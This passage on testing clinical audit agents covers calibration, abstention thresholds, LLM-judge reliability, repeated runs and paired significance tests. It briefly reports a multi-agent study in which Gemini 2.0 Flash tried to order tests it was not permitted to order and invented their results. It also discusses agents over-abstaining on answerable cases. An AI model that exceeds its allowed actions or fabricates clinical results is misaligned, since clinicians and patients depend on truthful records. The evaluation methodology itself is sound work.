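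A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence either. An agent that was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% confidence would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be the same whether a verdict was right or wrong. A tester should also check that accuracy is clearly higher among confident verdicts than among doubtful ones.

Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. About 36% of cases in the 148-case subset are undecidable, compared with 20% in the full benchmark, and all sixteen systems had a higher ECE on the subset. Sonnet 5's rose from 0.046 to 0.119. Small samples tend to inflate ECE, which may explain some of the increase, but agents that are overconfident about undecidable cases should also have a higher ECE when there are more of them.

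### The same agent in an ordinary hospital

A hospital's ordinary audits may contain far fewer undecidable cases than the benchmark does. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 cases are undecidable and GPT-5.5 has the same error rates as on the benchmark.

| | Benchmark | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable cases | 150 | 50 |
| Decidable cases | 600 | 950 |
| Over-commitments (38.7% of undecidable cases) | 58 | 19 |
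| Correct abstentions | 92 | 31 |
| Over-abstentions (7.7% of decidable cases) | 46 | 73 |
| Total abstentions | 138 | 104 |
| Share of abstentions that were unnecessary | 33% | 70% |

When GPT-5.5 abstains on the benchmark, the record is usually inadequate. In the hospital, seven in ten of the cases in which the same agent abstains will have an answer. Reviewers who keep finding unnecessary abstentions may start to skim them all and miss some of the 31 that are justified.

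If each review takes 20 minutes, the 104 abstentions take about 35 hours to review. About 24 of those hours are spent on cases the agent could have settled. The total is still less than the 333 hours needed to review all 1,000 cases by hand.

The 19 over-commitments are fewer but much harder to find, because they are among 896 definite verdicts. A reviewer who checked 100 of those verdicts at random would find about two over-commitments. The reviewer would also find ordinary mistakes, where the agent answered "yes" instead of "no" or the reverse. GPT-5.5 made about 70 ordinary mistakes on the benchmark's decidable cases, which corresponds to about 111 in the hospital. A hospital that looked only at the two abstention rates would miss these mistakes, which are the most common kind of error.

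The assumption that the error rates stay the same is also doubtful, because GPT-5.5 may over-abstain less on ordinary records than on the benchmark's deliberately difficult ones. Even if it did so at half the benchmark rate, more than half of its abstentions in the hospital would be unnecessary.

### Setting a threshold by the cost of each error

How cautious an agent should be depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong definite answer costs C, an unnecessary abstention costs A, and a definite answer in a particular case has a probability q of being wrong. Answering then has an expected cost of qC. Abstaining has an expected cost of (1 − q)A, because the review is unnecessary only if the answer would have been right. The agent should abstain when

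q > A / (A + C).

If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary review, the agent should abstain whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the two are equally bad, it should abstain only when that chance is above 50%. A low threshold would make sense for an audit that decides whether a patient needs to be called back, while a higher one could be used for an audit that counts how often doctors order a certain scan.

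The formula requires a realistic value of q. If an agent's verdicts are right only 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence, q for those verdicts is 20%, not 5%. A hospital can correct for this by measuring the agent's accuracy at each level of stated confidence on cases with known answers, then setting the threshold from those measurements. A threshold will not help much if the agent states nearly the same confidence every time.

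Error weights and base rates can also change which system looks better. Suppose an over-commitment counts as 2 points and an over-abstention as 1. On the benchmark, abstention errors would total 131 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 162 for GPT-5.5. In the hospital with 50 undecidable cases, GPT-5.5 would have the lower total, 111 to 128. Gemini 3.1 Pro would do better there only if an over-commitment counted about four times as much as an over-abstention. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also confused "yes" and "no" more often, in about 94 cases on the benchmark. If those errors also count as 2 points each, GPT-5.5 has the lower total in both settings.

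To do this calculation, a hospital needs to know what share of its own cases are undecidable, which clinicians could estimate by reading a random sample. If they found 10 undecidable cases in 200, the true share would probably be between about 3% and 9%. Across that range, GPT-5.5 would over-abstain on 70 to 75 of every 1,000 audits, so the hospital could plan its reviewers' time fairly well. The number of over-commitments would be much less certain, ranging from 12 to 35.

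## Checking the graders and interpreting the scores

The hospital in the last example planned its reviewers' time around GPT-5.5's published error rates. Those rates come from a single run of each case, and many of CliniCARE-Bench's other scores depend on how a language model judges the agent's report. Before relying on such figures, a tester should check the model's judgments, repeat the runs, and test whether the differences between systems are larger than chance would produce.

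### Regrading the same reports

Rule-based scores, such as verdict accuracy and retrieval coverage, come out the same every time. Finding coverage, claim-level precision and the process score depend on an LLM judge, normally GPT-5.5.

The easiest check is to give the judge the same reports twice. Chatrath and colleagues did this with 200 reports, 50 from each harness family. The judge repeated 97.9% of its 1,331 decisions about required findings, and 175 reports got the same finding coverage both times. The judge splits a report into claims differently each time, so the team could compare only the scores for claim-level precision, which moved by up to 0.02. The five Codex systems scored between 0.961 and 0.971 on claim-level precision, so they are indistinguishable given that variation. The gap between Codex and Claude Code is much too large to come from this noise.

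A judge can also be consistently wrong. If it always counts a scan order as proof that the scan was done, having it regrade the same answers won't reveal the mistake.

### Several judges and the meaning of kappa

Five models each graded every trace three times against the process rubrics. They disagreed on 16% of the criteria often enough that Chatrath and colleagues called those criteria contested. One of the worst concerned the time allowed for narrowing an antibiotic, and another concerned a heart failure treatment that was standard only in some years. The second is especially hard to apply in MIMIC-IV, where shifted dates hide the exact year of treatment. Experts who separately audited the rubrics had found the same criteria underspecified, so disagreement between the grading models seems to be a good way to find badly written criteria.

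The judges' overall agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.65 on the process criteria and 0.86 on whether a policy passage supports a claim. Kappa corrects for the agreement that judges would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judges gave each grade as often as they do now, but at random. The CliniCARE-Bench figures use Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges.

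Suppose two judges grade 100 runs for a required step. Each judge gives credit in 80 runs, and they agree on 90. Random grading at those rates would produce agreement on 68% of runs (0.8² + 0.2²), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32, or 0.69. Now suppose each judge flags a forbidden step in five runs, and they agree on 96. Raw agreement is higher, but chance agreement is now 90.5%, so kappa falls to 0.58. Both judges flag the same three runs, but only one judge flags each of four others.

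Defect-free accuracy depends on rare flags like these, because one flag removes all the credit for a correct verdict. If a rubric has five forbidden steps and the judge wrongly flags each of them in 2% of runs, about 9.6% of sound runs will lose their credit. GPT-5.5's results suggest that false flags were less common than this in its reports, since only 6.3% of its correct verdicts had a process defect. Even if all of those flags were false, the error rate would be about 1.3% per step. The results don't put a similar limit on how many shortcuts the judge may have missed.

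To find out whether the judges are right, a tester needs clinicians to grade the same traces. The published checks on CliniCARE-Bench's process grades mainly compare the judges with each other. In the ClinTraj study, clinicians and an LLM judge agreed poorly on potential harm, so they may not agree well here either. Two clinicians could each grade the same 100 decisions, half of which the judge had flagged, without seeing the judge's grades. The agreement between the clinicians would show how much agreement to reasonably expect from the judge.

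### A judge that also took the test

GPT-5.5 was one of the models tested, and it also voted on the reference verdicts and judged the reports. Its judging had no effect on verdict accuracy, which is scored by exact match with the reference. Panels of judges also checked the process grades and policy support, and Chatrath and colleagues found no sign that judges favored their own company's models on policy support. But GPT-5.5 was the only judge of claim-level precision and finding coverage.

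OpenAI's models, which ran in Codex, had the highest claim-level precision, but their finding coverage averaged 0.74, compared with 0.79 for the two Claude systems. A judge consistently biased toward its own company's models would probably have raised both scores, so these results don't show simple favoritism.

A tester can check for subtler favoritism by having a model from another company regrade the reports. The second judge may be stricter with everyone, so the tester can look for a change in the gap between systems. Suppose GPT-5.5 gives an OpenAI system 0.96 and a rival 0.88, while the second judge gives them 0.92 and 0.89. The gap has shrunk from 0.08 to 0.03, so at least one judge is treating the two systems differently. A third judge from a company with no system in the test could help show which one, and clinicians could check the claims on which the judges disagree. Chatrath and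 colleagues left a test with an independent judge for future work.

### Long traces graded in pieces

CliniCARE-Bench splits reports and traces longer than about 500,000 characters into pieces and counts a flag in any piece, so the judge has more chances to flag a long trace by mistake. If the judge wrongly flags each of five forbidden steps in 1% of the pieces it reads, 4.9% of sound runs will lose credit when the trace fits in one piece, and 14.0% will when it needs three.

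The report goes in the first piece, so a judge reading a later piece has less context. False credit for required steps also becomes more likely, so a long trace could raise the process score while lowering defect-free accuracy.

Whether this disadvantages verbose systems is untested. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash used the most tokens of the commercial systems and lost 11.9 and 13.9 points to process defects, which fits the concern. But Gemini 3.1 Pro used about half as many tokens and lost 14.8 points, and GPT-5.5 lost the least although it made more tool calls than any Gemini system. Token use is also only a rough guide to the length of the trace the judge reads.

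The problem may be rare, because tool results are capped at 12,000 characters and it would take at least 42 results of that length to fill one piece. Several systems made about that many calls per case, but most results are presumably shorter. However, the cap also means that if an agent retrieves ten years of laboratory values in one call, it may find a reading that the judge never sees.

A tester could settle whether splitting a trace changes its grade by taking traces that fit in one piece, splitting each into three, and comparing the new grades with the old ones. This wouldn't require running any agents again. Regrading the unsplit traces as well would show how much of the change is ordinary noise.

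### Running each case three times

An agent can give different verdicts on the same record, so one run per case doesn't show how dependable it is. Testers run each case k times and use three measures. Avg@k is the average accuracy across all runs, pass@k is the share of cases with at least one correct run, and pass^k is the share of cases in which every run is correct. The table shows four invented cases.

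| Case | Reference verdict | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | No | Yes | No |
| C | Lack of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | Lack of data | Yes |

Six of the twelve runs are correct, so avg@3 is 50%. Pass@3 is 75%, because only case C has no correct run, and pass^3 is 25%, because only case A is right every time. Pass@3 overstates how useful the agent would be to a hospital, because the hospital wouldn't know which of the three verdicts to believe.

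Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times on their subset of 148 cases. Several of these models have successors.

| Model | Avg@3 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Same verdict every time | Same wrong verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 82.4% | 64.2% | 79.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 82.4% | 60.8% | 76.4% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 80.4% | 63.5% | 77.0% | 13.5% |
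| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 79.7% | 59.5% | 78.4% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 72.3% | 48.0% | 68.9% | 20.9% |

Pass^3 was 8.3 to 12.6 points below the average. It would have been much lower if errors had been spread randomly across cases and runs. With an independent 72.7% chance of success on every case in every run, Opus 4.8 would have got about 38% of cases right three times and 98% right at least once. Instead, it kept failing on many of the same cases. The published figures imply that repeating the question and taking the majority verdict would therefore have changed each system's accuracy by little more than a point in either direction.

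When a system gave the same verdict in all three runs, that verdict was wrong 18% to 30% of the time, depending on the system. Agreement between runs is therefore informative, but it does not prove that a verdict is correct. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict every time in 114 cases and was right in 94 of them (82%). In the other 34 cases, only 36% of its runs were correct. A hospital could send cases like those 34 to a person, but it would pay for three runs of every case and still miss the 20 cases in which GPT-5.5 gave the same wrong verdict every time.

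Some repeated errors may be faults in the benchmark. Clinicians' checks imply that roughly 6% of the reference verdicts are wrong, and an agent that consistently reads such a case correctly will appear to repeat the same mistake. Cases in which several systems repeatedly give the same "wrong" verdict are good candidates for another clinical review.

The drop was larger on PhysicianBench, where GPT-5.5 averaged 46% but completed only 28% of the tasks in all three runs. A task counts only if the agent passes every checkpoint, so a run can fail at more points. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed 57.4% of the tasks at least once. They call the average "pass@1", which means the same as avg@3 when there are three runs.

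### Comparing two systems

Systems in a benchmark all take the same cases, so a good comparison looks at their results case by case. Cases that both systems get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them. McNemar's test therefore uses only the cases that exactly one system gets right, and calculates how often chance would divide them so unevenly. In both of these invented comparisons on 100 cases, system A scores 75% and system B scores 67%.

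| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 65 | 10 | 2 | 23 | 0.04 |
| Second comparison | 51 | 24 | 16 | 9 | 0.27 |

The gap is the same in both results, but only the first is hard to explain by chance. A tester who sees only the two averages can't tell which result they have.

On the 148-case subset, Chatrath and colleagues compared all 120 pairs of systems. Eleven pairs had a p-value below 0.05, although about six could be expected to by chance even if all the systems were equally good. None of the differences remained significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter limit when there are many comparisons.

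Tests on the full set of 750 cases can detect smaller differences than tests on the subset. Chatrath and colleagues recommend paired tests for the full set but report them only for the subset. A paired test would not show a significant difference between the top two systems. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 5 by four cases, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.125, however many cases the two systems disagreed on.

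Each scenario has only 30 cases. A system that gets 24 of them right scores 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%. Even if system B never beats system A on a case, A has to beat B on at least six, a lead of 20 percentage points, for the test to give a p-value below 0.05.

This is also a reason to be cautious about rankings that reverse between scenarios, as they did in 30.2% of CliniCARE-Bench's comparisons. The average gap between two systems on the full benchmark is about 4.2 points. If one system is right and the other wrong in a quarter of cases (an assumption, since the figure isn't published), chance alone would reverse about 26% of such comparisons and tie another 13%. Most of the reversals may therefore be noise, though not the largest gaps, such as the one in the diabetic ketoacidosis audit. A hospital that cares about one kind of audit should test more cases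 of that kind, since measuring an accuracy near 80% to within 5 points takes about 250.

### More reasoning effort

Chatrath and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the 148 cases at three settings for how much it reasons before answering. It got 71.6% right at low effort and 72.3% at both medium and high, while its output grew by 72% from low to high. The paired tests showed no difference in accuracy. The researchers infer that the difficulty lies in finding evidence and choosing between the verdicts rather than in the depth of reasoning.

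The experiment is too small to support that firmly. When Opus 4.8 repeated the same cases with the same settings, one run was right and the other wrong on about 12% of them. At that rate, the margin of error for a difference between two settings is roughly 5 or 6 points, so the experiment could have missed a useful gain. It also covers only one model. The result is still a good reason for a hospital to compare settings on its own cases before paying for the highest one.

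### Good parts that make a worse system

A hospital might prefer to build its own system from the best parts, with one model to gather evidence and another to interpret it. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on the abdominal pain cases that Hager and colleagues used. They gave eight models 1,190 cases and chose the best model for each of three jobs. The chosen models, all now old, were GPT-4o for gathering information, GPT-4.1 for classifying laboratory results as high, normal or low, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for making the diagnosis.

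On another 1,190 cases, this "Best of Breed" system diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly. The best of the other multi-agent systems diagnosed 77.4% correctly, and the best single model 75.6%. Best of Breed scored well on gathering and interpreting information, but only two of the 25 other multi-agent systems were less accurate.

The trouble arose when one model handed over to the next. In 7.1% of cases, GPT-4o stopped before it had gathered enough information, often without a scan for patients with pancreatitis. Gemini 2.0 Flash then tried to order tests itself, which it wasn't allowed to do, and invented the results. This happened in 165 cases, compared with five invented results in the best system. That system also used these two models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gathered and interpreted the information and GPT-4o made the diagnosis.

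The choice of component scores explains part of the paradox. Bedi and colleagues picked the information gatherer by dividing its coverage of recommended tests by the number of tests it ordered, which favors systems that order fewer tests. Across the 34 systems, this ratio had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). Gemini 2.0 Flash was chosen as the diagnostician based on its score when it gathered its own information, so that score didn't show how well it would work with information gathered by another model. Better component tests might have avoided the bad combination, but the hospital would still have to test the assembled system, and test it again whenever it replaced a part.

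### Choosing a task from separate scores

No single score shows whether an agent suits a task. The table lists four scores for three systems from the August 2026 evaluation, along with two composite scores that a buyer might calculate from them.

| Score | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Matters most when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 76.1% | 75.6% | 72.7% | Staff act on the verdict |
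| Supported claims | 96.4% | 88.4% | 90.3% | Reviewers rely on the citations |
| Required findings covered | 76.3% | 84.3% | 60.4% | Reviewers won't read the full record |
| Abstained on undecidable cases | 61.3% | 68.0% | 78.7% | A wrong definite answer is costly |
| Average of the four | 77.5% | 79.1% | 75.5% | |
| Average with claims counted twice | 81.3% | 80.9% | 78.5% | |

Claude Opus 5 leads on the simple average, but GPT-5.5 leads if supported claims count twice. Neither weighting is more correct. The simple average also puts Gemini 3.1 Pro within 4 points of Claude Opus 5, despite its low coverage of required findings.

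It makes more sense to set a minimum for each score that the task depends on. If reviewers will check every citation, for example, a hospital might require at least 95% of claims to be supported and tolerate more unnecessary abstentions. It should also look at defect-free accuracy, over-abstention, calibration and pass^3. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather argue that benchmarks should also cover resource use. The average cost per case was $0.95 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, $1.51 for GPT-5.5 and $2.05 for Claude Opus 5.

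The hospital also needs scores for the specific job. *Measuring Healthcare AI Where It Actually Works* (Krishnan, 2026) reports 88% accuracy on writing clinical notes and 56% on assigning diagnosis codes. The 72% average would make the coding look safer than it is. In CliniCARE-Bench, the sixteen systems averaged 91.7% when judging whether care in a patient's last days matched the documented goals, but 58.5% when judging whether doctors reversed a blood thinner correctly. The end-of-life audit therefore looks like a better place to start.

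If 27 of the 30 patients in a scenario had the same reference verdict, an agent could score 90% by giving that verdict every time. A tester should therefore publish the score for always choosing the most common verdict as a baseline.

### Newer models and local tests

Several developers have released newer models since Chatrath and colleagues published their scores, but a hospital can't assume that a newer version will be better at the hospital's task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.5 on CliniCARE-Bench. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 completed 29.3% of PhysicianBench tasks, compared with 31.7% for Opus 4.6, though that difference is small enough to be noise. But Stanford HAI reports that the MedAgentBench team saw surprisingly large improvements from newer models, so old scores can also understate how well current agents perform.

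Chatrath and colleagues are adding CliniCARE-Bench to MedHELM, a framework that organizes tests of language models around 121 medical tasks, and plan to add PhysicianBench too. This should make it easier to keep the scores up to date, because testers could run a new model on several benchmarks through the same software. MedHELM's published results have used win rates, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. A model's win rate can rise just because weaker models were added, so a hospital should look at the underlying scores.

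None of these benchmarks can replace a test on the hospital's own records. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a Stanford and Harvard review that found claims of physician-level performance often rest on narrow or controlled tests. CliniCARE-Bench also has no human score to compare with the agents' scores of 65% to 76%, and Chatrath and colleagues warn against treating the clinicians' review of the reference verdicts as a human score.

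A hospital could fill that gap by running the agent silently alongside its auditors for a few months. It would fix the model version, prompts, tools and passing scores in advance, then have the agent and an auditor review each new case independently. When they disagree, a senior clinician would read the record without knowing which verdict came from the agent. The clinician should also read a random sample of the cases where the agent and auditor agree, because both can make the same mistake.

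The number of cases checked limits what the hospital can conclude. If the clinician checks 100 of the agent's verdicts and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. If the clinician checks 300 and finds none, the rate could still be as high as about 1%.
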